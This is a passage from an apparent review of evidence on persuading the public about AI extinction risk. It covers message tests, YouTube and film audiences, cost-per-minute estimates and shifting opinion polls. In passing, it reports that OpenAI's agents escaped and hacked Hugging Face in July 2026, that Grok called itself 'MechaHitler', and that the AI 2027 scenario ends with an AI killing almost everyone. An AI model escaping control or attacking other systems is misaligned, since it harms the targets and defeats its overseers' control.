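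This effect has a poor replication record. For *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 labs with 2,220 participants repeated a classic experiment of this kind and could not reproduce the result under any conditions. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reported more failed replications. Hundreds of published studies support the theory, but journals are more likely to publish successes than failures. Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 800 of these studies with that bias in mind. A critic of the field, writing in Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), thinks their review may put an end to the theory.

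One part of the theory has held up better. *Registered Replication Report Study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012* (2025), which covered 22 labs and 3,447 participants, found that reminders of death do bring death-related thoughts to mind. But the effect was stronger without a delay, whereas the theory usually predicts that such thoughts return after a delay, once people stop suppressing them. The finding also doesn't show that thinking about death makes people reject warnings about it.

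The MaxDiff results don't fit well with the explanation that thoughts of death put people off, either. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people in large numbers, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. The theme of children brought to mind teenage suicides, which focus groups mentioned repeatedly. If the explanation were right, both themes should have done poorly too.

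Researchers could easily run a direct test of whether fear of death is the obstacle by comparing a message about extinction with one about permanent loss of control, which people would survive. If fear of death is the obstacle, the second message should do clearly better.

### Exponential growth and personal reference

The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, a bias psychologists have known about since the 1970s. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. If a system can do one-hour tasks now, someone who expects it to gain another hour every seven months will predict tasks of about 10 hours after five years. Doubling every seven months gives about 380 hours.

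Many people, then, probably do underestimate how fast AI could improve. But that should also make them worry less about their jobs, and warnings about jobs still ranked first. Most people also don't think AI is moving slowly. In January 2026, 57 percent told Blue Rose Research that it was advancing too fast, and only 2 percent said too slowly. Researchers could test the explanation by showing half of a sample the arithmetic above before asking everyone to compare messages.

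The third explanation is that people have trouble engaging with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the "self-reference effect", people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Remembering a warning is different from acting on it, but two recent sets of experiments come closer to testing what moves people to act.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives with help from an AI that knew their circumstances. One experiment, with 1,007 people, used stories in which cuts to science funding had left the writer waiting 14 months for a medical specialist. Another, with 894 people, used stories in which a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the writer's daily life. A control group used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

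In both experiments, the personal story made the danger feel much closer. The effects on opinion were very different:

| Subject | How close the danger felt | Support for action |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding | +0.80 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | +0.90 | +0.67 |

The figures are in standard deviations above the control group. If the answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.67 puts the average person above about 75 percent of the control group, and a rise of 0.10 puts them above 54 percent. The researchers had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarizing. They also used more questions to measure opinion in that experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

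*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports that, in a climate experiment with American parents, a letter from a parent's own future child worked no better than one from a generic person in the future. Personal reference therefore helps only sometimes, but it is the most plausible of the three explanations. The satellite result suggests a way around the problem. Few people have lived through a cyberattack on satellites, yet a few minutes of writing made it feel relevant. Researchers could try the same exercise with loss of control over AI.

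Trippenbach and colleagues address the counterexample of nuclear war, which was also abstract and still inspired a mass movement. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. When they wrote in 2025, AI had no comparable event.

### Warnings before and after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held shortly before and after the details of the hack became widely known. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

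In its late July script, Engagious told participants to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

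The report doesn't give the number of participants or any scores. The August groups also had different participants, and Engagious had changed other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. The attack may therefore explain only part of the result. Still, the result fits Bengio's account of what changed his mind.

Engagious recommends starting with present problems, then describing the attack, and only then mentioning catastrophe and what the government could do about it. Like the MaxDiff study, this recommendation suggests starting with jobs and children, but it still includes the threat to humanity. Participants supported the six policies in the July script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific measures, such as a "kill switch", more readily than "more regulation" in general.

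*UK Compass*, a project that ran dial tests on five policy messages, also found that specific messages work better. The strongest ones identified who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done.

### Should a warning be blunt?

The MaxDiff study compares warnings by subject, but campaigners also disagree about tone. Scott Alexander, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Astral Codex Ten, once asked MIRI why he should recommend it for a grant over better-connected groups. MIRI answered that it had "moral clarity".

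Alexander belongs to the other camp, which he calls incrementalist. Its members put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5 to 30 percent and want to keep AI companies honest, support the more responsible ones and study how AI systems form goals. They think a cautious tone keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky and Soares think these measures are far too weak and that a clear, unhedged case might rouse the public against AI. Each camp believes its own message is also better publicity, though neither wants to change what it says for that reason.

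The best evidence for a blunt message is that the public already agrees with much of it. In January 2026, 69 percent of Americans told Blue Rose Research that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and 17 percent said mostly beneficial. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters, and 83 percent of the Republicans among them, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the true figures may be lower. Polls from autumn 2026 are a better test of how worried the public is. Supporters of bluntness can also point out that most newcomers at Soares's Harvard talk raised their estimates.

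The incrementalists can reply that people may share a fear without liking the person who shouts about it, as some of the book's reviewers did. Alexander also thinks the book's section on military strikes against rogue data centers gives hostile critics an easy target. He would have said only that the plan follows standard arms control practice.

A January 2026 survey offers some support for a gentle tone. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters unattributed quotations. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI should "cultivate moral discernment", while 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man" and for a rich elite. But a call for moral discernment commits nobody to anything, so almost anyone can agree with it, and neither quotation mentioned extinction.

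Blunt messages about AI can do well when their subject is not extinction. Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 political videos in surveys and found that populist ones about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. Its example claims that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, accuses politicians of working "for the bots", and then promises a guaranteed job. If this blunt message works and a warning of extinction does not, the reason is probably the subject or the promise. But the videos were meant to win votes, and viewers may have liked the promise without believing the forecast.

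None of these tests varies only the tone. Researchers could give one group a page arguing that superintelligence will kill everyone, another group the same page with "will" changed to "could well", and a third group nothing. They could then count how many people in each group send a letter to Congress. The blunt page might persuade fewer people but produce more letters, in which case both camps would be partly right.

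### The reasons people give

Campaigners could also ask people why they are unconvinced. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans the extinction statement and asked whether they agreed and why. It then sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
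| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| It is science fiction | 3% |

The most common reason may partly reflect the statement's wording, which places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and so prompts people to compare them. Someone who thinks nuclear war is worse might still support strict rules for AI. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43 percent versus 28 percent), and many of them mentioned climate change.

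Hardly anyone objected that the warnings sounded like science fiction, though campaigners often worry about this. Participants in the August focus groups brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves but still took the danger seriously.

"Not yet" is harder to interpret, because a danger that does not exist yet may still need years of preparation. Alexander has an explanation that may apply here. People hear many warnings that would change everything if true, about falling sperm counts or dying insects as well as AI. They can't investigate them all, and acting on each would demand a lot of them, so they wait for firmer evidence. When asked to justify waiting, they give whatever argument comes to mind. If he is right, refuting that argument will not change their minds, but an event like the Hugging Face attack might.

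Rethink Priorities similarly cautions that its own respondents may not know why they hold an opinion, and that the reasons they write down may be rationalizations. In a well-known demonstration from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they had chosen based on quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered.

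The same caution applies to the MaxDiff study, which relies on people knowing what would move them to act. It also applies to what people who already worry about AI say persuaded them. Alexander says he still meets MIT students working on AI safety who publicly credit their academic adviser for their interest in the field but privately admit that it came from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

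## Podcasts, videos and films: audiences and measured effects

Podcasts, videos and films can spend an hour or more on the argument about AI risk, while a message test gives people a sentence or two. The most popular ones get millions of views. Their makers know a lot about how many people watch and for how long, but very little about whether watching changes anyone's mind.

### Who watches, and for how long

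On 16 June 2025 Hinton appeared on The Diary Of A CEO (2025), a podcast with 12 million subscribers on YouTube. The interview had 9.2 million views there by August. According to its description, the interview explains why there is "a real 20% chance" of human extinction. That figure is the top of the 10 to 20 percent range that Sanders quoted from Hinton.

Figures for other guests are vaguer. Holistic News' *Superintelligence Will Destroy Humanity* reports "millions of views" for an interview on the same podcast with Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville computer scientist who thinks safe superintelligence is impossible. He also appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast that July, but Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan's Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* gives no audience figure. MIRI's figure of millions for Yudkowsky and Soares combines podcasts with their other appearances.

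Michael Trazzi, who makes podcasts and short clips about AI safety, says that viewers of his most popular episodes watch an average of 12 percent of an episode. He gave the figure in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen (2025), *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*. At that rate, the average viewer of a 90-minute interview would watch about 11 minutes.

The most successful story about AI risk in recent years is probably *AI 2027*, which a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published online in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research while racing a Chinese rival. In one of its two endings, the AI kills almost everyone. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a New York Times columnist that he had read it. He still doubted that the United States could risk a pause, because China might not pause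 too.

*AI 2027* reached a much larger audience as a video. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers in areas such as AI risk, adapted it for its YouTube channel, AI in Context. 80,000 Hours (2025) had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views and got 8.9 million by December. People watched for 1.4 million hours in total, an average of between nine and ten minutes per view, or 29 percent of the video's length. A second video, about xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million views. 80,000 Hours reported that by March 2026 the two videos had passed 10 million and 3 million views. It had just released a third, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

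*AI 2027* seems to attract viewers no matter who makes the video. A BBC World Service video about the scenario was also unusually popular, and another YouTuber's version got 8.1 times her average audience. 80,000 Hours thinks the story format helps because people want to know what happens next.

These audiences are self-selected, and YouTube's recommendations make them more so. 80,000 Hours announced its first video in a newsletter to 500,000 people. The share of people who clicked on it rose as YouTube began recommending it to others, probably because YouTube recommends videos to people who are likely to watch them. The 97.3 percent approval among those who pressed "like" or "dislike" therefore doesn't show how a typical adult would respond.

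Cinema audiences for the subject have been much smaller. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher, follows an expectant father who asks leading figures in AI what world his child will grow up in. It opened in 786 American theaters on 27 March 2026. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026) records takings of $1,271,825 in two weeks and a 61 percent fall from the first weekend to the second. If a ticket cost $12, about 106,000 people saw it. That estimate excludes everyone who watched at home after the video release on 14 April. *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary on climate change, took about $24 million in American cinemas.

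The film's website asks people to "demand a seat at the table" and sign up for a newsletter. By early April, 6,948 people had signed up, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Theatres Show Apocalyptic-Yet-Optimistic New Movie, 'The AI Doc'* (2026). If they had all seen the film in a cinema, they would make up about 7 percent of ticket buyers, but some may have found the website another way, and signing up for a newsletter is a very small step.

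### What a minute of attention costs

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen wanted donors to be able to compare AI safety projects in the way that the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities. They started with YouTube because its figures are public. Abramovitch and Chen multiply a channel's views by the length of its videos and by the share of each video that people watch. They then apply three weights and divide by the cost:

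views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment ÷ cost

The audience weight is 1 for an average person anywhere in the world, and higher for someone with more influence. Fidelity is how well the message gets across, and alignment is how closely it matches the one the donor wants to spread.

Abramovitch and Chen's reference point for fidelity is Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about ten years. They estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of his videos, assuming that the average viewer watched a third of each, and put the cost at $1 million. Miles replied with his own figures, which include his appearances on another channel, Computerphile.

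| | First estimate | Miles's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 31.6 million | 143.7 million |
| Cost | $1 million | $0.3 million |
| Minutes per dollar | 32 | 479 |
| After an audience weight of 12 | 379 | 5,747 |

The second result is about 15 times the first, and neither is clearly right. The $300,000 is only the grant money Miles believes he received, whereas Chen says the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles gave up. Neither column includes the producers' costs for the extra minutes on Computerphile.

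Both results depend on the audience weight of 12. Abramovitch chose it after asking roughly 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. All of them named Miles, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. But four of the 50 already worked in the field, and Abramovitch met the rest mostly at a shared workspace and a social event popular with people interested in AI safety. Anyone who had watched Miles and lost interest was unlikely to be there. With a weight of 4, which Abramovitch and Chen gave the audience of another channel, Rational Animations, the first result falls from 379 to 126.

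Abramovitch also points out that US GDP per person is about seven times the world average, so an American audience might deserve a weight of 7 for its resources alone. This weighting is a reasonable way to think about influence, but it doesn't show whether the audience was persuaded.

80,000 Hours made a similar calculation for its *AI 2027* video. Including staff time, the video cost about $160,000, or 11 cents for each hour that someone watched. Abramovitch and Chen put the cost at $126,000, which would make it 9 cents. The result depends far more on how much an hour of watching is worth. 80,000 Hours thinks it is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, because viewers pay less attention and are less likely to be the people it wants to reach. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the video therefore cost between 34 cents and $34 for the equivalent of each hour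 of reading.

The formula also gives 60 people watching for a minute the same value as one person watching for an hour. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the second adds up to more minutes. In a ranking of ten projects by views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, while the *AI 2027* video had 36 and Miles had 7.

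Advertising rates suggest that longer videos influence people more. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, says that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times more for a view of a long video than for a view of a short clip. They have money at stake and can often check whether viewers buy the product. But this is only indirect evidence, because buying a product is very different from coming to fear extinction.

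*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to Abramovitch and Chen, argues that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. 80,000 Hours admits that it has no good data on who watches its videos or whether the videos change behavior, and that it isn't sure what it wants viewers to do. A commenter from an animal charity wrote that many groups likewise make documentaries about farm animals without clear evidence that this is a cost-effective way to help the animals.

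In another comment on Abramovitch and Chen's post, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory estimates that articles and videos his group placed in the media have changed the minds of about 1.8 million people. He bases this on surveys in which an average of 22 percent of people changed their minds, which implies an audience of about 8 million. But the people surveyed were paid to read or watch, and he admits that his audience figures rely mostly on newspaper circulation and may be too high. If only one in ten people who received the newspaper read the article, the total would be 180,000. Even that would be too high, because the Observatory's method counts every rise and ignores every fall.

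### Does watching make people worry, or do the worried watch?

Surveys have linked exposure to science fiction with more negative views of AI. In *Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Lee analyzed a national survey of 1,541 Americans. About 26 percent reported a heightened fear of robots and AI, and exposure to science fiction was one predictor of that fear. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons.

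These correlations could exist even if films and podcasts never changed anyone's mind. Suppose 300 people in a town of 1,000 already worry about AI when a podcast about AI risk launches. If 20 percent of the worried people subscribe (60 people) and 10 percent of the others do (70 people), a survey would find that 46 percent of subscribers are worried, compared with 28 percent of everyone else.

The podcast could even reduce worry. If 10 of the worried subscribers listened and stopped worrying, 38 percent of subscribers would still be worried, well above the share in the rest of the town. A third factor, such as occupation, could also explain the difference, since programmers may listen to more technology podcasts and hear more about AI at work.

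In an experiment within their survey, Young and Carpenter reminded some people, chosen at random, of popular culture before asking about autonomous weapons. The reminder strengthened the link between films and opposition to the weapons among the heaviest consumers of science fiction. Because the choice was random, the reminder probably caused the difference. This suggests that people use films they have seen when they think about a policy, but it does not show that the films gave them their opinion.

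Many scholars think that fiction misleads people about AI. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in 2020. The academics complained that popular stories are about either miracle cures or machines taking over, and they wanted more about ordinary uses, such as care for the elderly. Chubb and colleagues conclude that the dominant stories distract and mislead the public, but they interviewed no members of the public. Hoes and Gilardi tested the public and found little sign that headlines about extinction distract people from AI's present harms.

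No one appears to have run a randomized trial of podcasts about AI risk or tested a full-length film about it. Two experiments on other subjects come close to what such a trial would involve.

In September 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid a random group of regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week. After a month, these viewers knew more about the stories CNN had covered, and some of their attitudes had become more moderate. About two months later, most of the effect had faded, and most of the viewers had gone back to watching Fox. The effect of one alarming podcast interview about AI might also fade if the listener then returns to programs about sports.

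In a year-long trial in Rwanda, Elizabeth Levy Paluck randomly assigned communities to listen together to a radio soap opera about either reconciliation or health (*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, 2009). The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it changed what they thought other people considered normal and how they behaved. For example, they became readier to voice disagreement. Soares hoped that his and Yudkowsky's book would likewise make people readier to speak up, an effect that a survey of p(doom) could miss completely.

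### Nuclear war on television

Trippenbach and colleagues say that *The Day After* changed public opinion and policy. The film shows Soviet missiles hitting Kansas City and survivors in a nearby town dying of radiation sickness. About 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983, far more than have watched any video about AI risk.

The best-known survey of the audience, *Before and After The Day After* (1986), found almost no change in opinions on nuclear policy. William Adams and colleagues interviewed Americans by telephone shortly before and shortly after the broadcast. They had expected the film to shift opinions.

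The film may have changed few opinions for several reasons. Americans had lived with the threat of nuclear war for over 30 years, so they may have learned little from it. Similarly, the people at Soares's Harvard talk who already knew the arguments about AI well changed their views least. ABC also followed the film with a live discussion in which Henry Kissinger, Carl Sagan and others disagreed about what to do, much like the debate in which Bengio and Tegmark failed to gain votes. And a viewer horrified by nuclear war could support either disarmament or a stronger deterrent.

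President Reagan's reaction to the film may have mattered more than the poll. He saw it at Camp David on 10 October, before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it was very effective and left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. The film was at most one of many influences, because Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years and had a new Soviet leader to negotiate with.

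Abramovitch and Chen's formula allows for such cases, and they suggest that an audience consisting only of the American president might have a weight as high as a billion. On that scale, Reagan's viewing alone would count for ten times as much as the viewing of 100 million people with a weight of 1. The figure is extreme and nobody can check it, but it shows why total audience size or average change in opinion may be a poor measure of a film's political effect.

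### Climate films

The 2004 disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* shows climate change bringing on a new ice age within days. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (Leiserowitz, 2004) reports a survey of Americans taken a few weeks after the film opened. Of those who had seen it, 83 percent were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who had not. Viewers also rated various disasters as more likely than non-viewers did, and were more willing to act on climate change.

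Leiserowitz controlled for differences such as age and political views, but worried people may still have been more likely to see the film. About a tenth of American adults had seen it in a cinema, so even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised the national figure by only about one point, which an ordinary poll can't reliably detect.

Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed British filmgoers who saw *The Day After Tomorrow* for their paper *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006). After the film, viewers were more concerned about climate change and many wanted to do something about it, but they thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely than they had before. Many found it hard to tell science from fiction in the film, and they may have discounted the real danger along with the exaggerated version.

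So a film can draw attention to AI risk while making viewers think it less likely. After watching a film about a superintelligence that kills everyone, a viewer might be more interested in AI and more willing to sign a petition, but have a lower p(doom). A study that measured only one of these changes would misjudge the film's overall effect.

Studies of *An Inconvenient Truth* provide better evidence about whether films change what people do. In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), the economist Grant Jacobsen compared purchases of carbon offsets in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with purchases in areas farther away. Carbon offsets are payments to projects that reduce greenhouse gases. In the two months after the film's release, purchases in the nearby areas rose by 50 percent relative to the others.

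Jacobsen measured purchases of carbon offsets rather than asking people how they felt, so there was no demand effect. Comparing areas by their distance from a cinema is also better than comparing people who bought tickets with people who didn't. People near the cinemas may already have been more environmentally minded, but purchases in areas near and far from the cinemas had followed similar patterns at other times. But very few households bought offsets, so a 50 percent rise could mean an increase from 2 households in 100,000 to 3.

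The effect was also brief. Jacobsen found little evidence that people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later. In *An Inconvenient Truth Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010), Jessica Nolan surveyed people who saw the same film and found that their knowledge, concern and willingness to act rose immediately afterward. A month later, that willingness had not necessarily led to action.

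In Shapira, *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, Tremper, a producer of *The AI Doc*, recalls that his father leaned forward while watching it, said "Wow" and fully understood the message. Liron Shapira, who hosts the AI risk program *Doom Debates*, replies that many people agree in the moment and walk away thinking it is a crazy world, but that their concern then "kind of dissipates".

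### How a story persuades

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation". An absorbed reader pictures the scenes, cares what happens to the characters and stops noticing their surroundings. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, who developed the idea, think that this leaves people with less attention for finding fault, and that events in a story can affect them somewhat like their own experiences.

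In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Green and Brock had students read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story, such as the belief that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Absorbed readers also circled less when asked to mark anything that rang false. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made no difference.

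This may explain why the fictional extinction scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* helped to persuade cipher despite its plot holes, but not dvd, who stopped to question the AI's motives. Some viewers of 80,000 Hours' adaptation also had trouble. One thought it was too technical for a general audience, and another could not work out why the AI in the story behaved as it did, and stopping to puzzle over the plot breaks a viewer's absorption in it.

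Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined dozens of experiments in *Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (2016). They reported the effects as correlations, where 0 means stories have no effect and 1 is the maximum.

| Outcome | Correlation with exposure to a story |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 |
| Attitudes | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.17 |
| Behavior | 0.23 |

The figure for behavior is the least certain because it comes from only five experiments. A correlation of 0.17 means that the average person who read or watched a story agreed with it more strongly than about 63 percent of those who did not. If people's estimates of p(doom) have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier example of a book trial, an effect of that size would raise the average by about 9 points, a little more than the 6.8 points the Existential Risk Observatory found for articles and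 videos. But few of these stories were about dangers nobody has experienced, so the effect for AI could easily be smaller.

*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), by Markus Appel and Tobias Richter, reports an experiment in which people read a story containing false claims about the real world. Readers believed the claims more strongly two weeks later than they had immediately after reading. One explanation is that people remember a claim longer than they remember that it came from fiction. If the same happens with stories about AI, a survey taken immediately after a film may underestimate its effect on belief, even if viewers' wish to act fades over time.

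Stories can persuade people of false claims as easily as true ones. One critic objected that 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027* video makes no argument, and some YouTube commenters called it speculative or alarmist. Viewers persuaded by a plausible series of events may be unable to answer an objection to it later.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Trippenbach and colleagues' point about Hiroshima implies that *The Day After* worked because viewers could connect it with a real event, which a film about an AI takeover would lack. They add that films such as *The Terminator* give people something to picture, but leave them associating the danger with heroes and killer robots.

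The film studies don't fit this argument well, because a film does not seem to need a past event as a reference point to raise concern. Audiences already knew about Hiroshima when *The Day After* aired, but the film barely changed poll results. *The Day After Tomorrow* showed a sudden ice age, which nobody had lived through, and its viewers became more concerned. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different methods.

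Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that Americans were already so afraid of nuclear war before 1983, because they knew about Hiroshima, that the film could add little. On this view, a real disaster persuades people far more than a film about one. The response of the August 2026 focus groups to the Hugging Face attack is consistent with this. If this view is right, a film could also change opinion more on AI than on nuclear war, because most people know less about AI.

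The lesson from *The Day After Tomorrow* probably applies more directly. Films about AI have been exaggerated for decades, so audiences are used to discounting them. A documentary avoids some of this problem, and *AI 2027* gives dates and describes ordinary corporate decisions to try to avoid it. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt this is enough, because people who underestimate exponential growth will find the scenario unrealistic anyway.

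Viewers of *An Inconvenient Truth* could buy a carbon offset the same evening, which also made the film's effect easy to measure. People who watch a film about superintelligence have nothing comparable to buy, and writing to a legislator or joining a protest takes more effort and has effects that are harder to see. 80,000 Hours built a new web page for its third video to help people find a next step, but one commenter complained that it offered little to anyone who did not want to work in AI safety.

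A proper test of one of these videos would cost far less than making it. Researchers could pay 400 people $10 each to watch either the *AI 2027* video or an unrelated one of the same length. With 200 people in each group, they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 7-point difference in p(doom), again assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. The payments would total $4,000, or 2.5 percent of what the video cost. A second survey a month later would add little to the cost.

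## Opinion polls before and after books, incidents and insider warnings

National polls include people whom studies of readers and audiences leave out, such as those who have never heard of a book on AI risk. On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In April 2023, only 4 percent had picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. The pollsters asked very different questions, so the gap between the two figures does not show that books, incidents and insiders persuaded most of the country in between. Pollsters who repeated the same question found much smaller changes.

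### Different questions in the same month

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned. Later that month, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults and adjusted the results to match the population. It found that 22 percent thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9 percent within 10 years. When it asked for the most likely cause of extinction, 42 percent picked nuclear war and 4 percent picked AI.

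These answers are compatible. Suppose Luis thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity and nuclear war has a 10 percent chance. He is concerned about AI, but he wouldn't call extinction by AI moderately likely, and he picks nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction. A pollster could count him as worried or unworried, depending on the question.

Poll results also depend on how many answers people may choose. When Rethink Priorities allowed one choice, 8 percent picked a pandemic. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) allowed up to three, and 26 percent did. The extra choices could account for this difference even if no one had become more afraid of disease.

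Later polls on AI and extinction varied just as widely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a third poll from the same week as Politico's.

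| Date | Pollster | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | The single most likely cause of human extinction | AI 4%, nuclear war 42% |
| July 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | The extinction statement | 70% of voters agreed |
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% of voters said likely |
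| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico | How big the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least "moderate" |
| 16–18 September 2026 | YouGov for CBS News | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

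The polls' different questions explain these results better than a change in opinion, which would require the share of Americans who feared extinction to have halved between October 2025 and June 2026, then more than doubled by September. People can call a risk "moderate" without thinking it likely. For example, the skeptic who told the Forecasting Research Institute that 1 percent is a high risk could have answered "significant" to Politico and "not likely" to The Argument.

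Polls can get different results even when they use the same sentence. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of adults agreed with the extinction statement. A month later, the AI Policy Institute found that 70 percent of voters agreed with it.

Results of policy polls also depend on the options offered. When Politico's pollster asked people to choose between pausing and continuing AI development, 48 percent chose a pause and 31 percent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent wanted to slow down. Some people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have preferred a slowdown if it had been an option.

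Mentioning rivals in a poll question may also change the answer. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), only 14 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said staying at the forefront of innovation mattered more than safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll ten days earlier, 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

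Three polls from 2026 asked whether AI was developing too fast. In January, 57 percent told Blue Rose Research that it was. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71 percent from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 64 percent from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The lower figure in October is more likely due to differences in the pollsters' samples or question wording than to Americans becoming less worried after AI agents hacked a company and insiders warned of extinction.

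### The same question over three years

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare because most surveys capture only one moment. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is one of the few on extinction that a pollster has repeated for years. YouGov asked it again in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023), in late 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs), twice in 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

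| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then rose by 9 points by April 2026, which returned it almost to its starting level after three years of books, podcasts, films and open letters.

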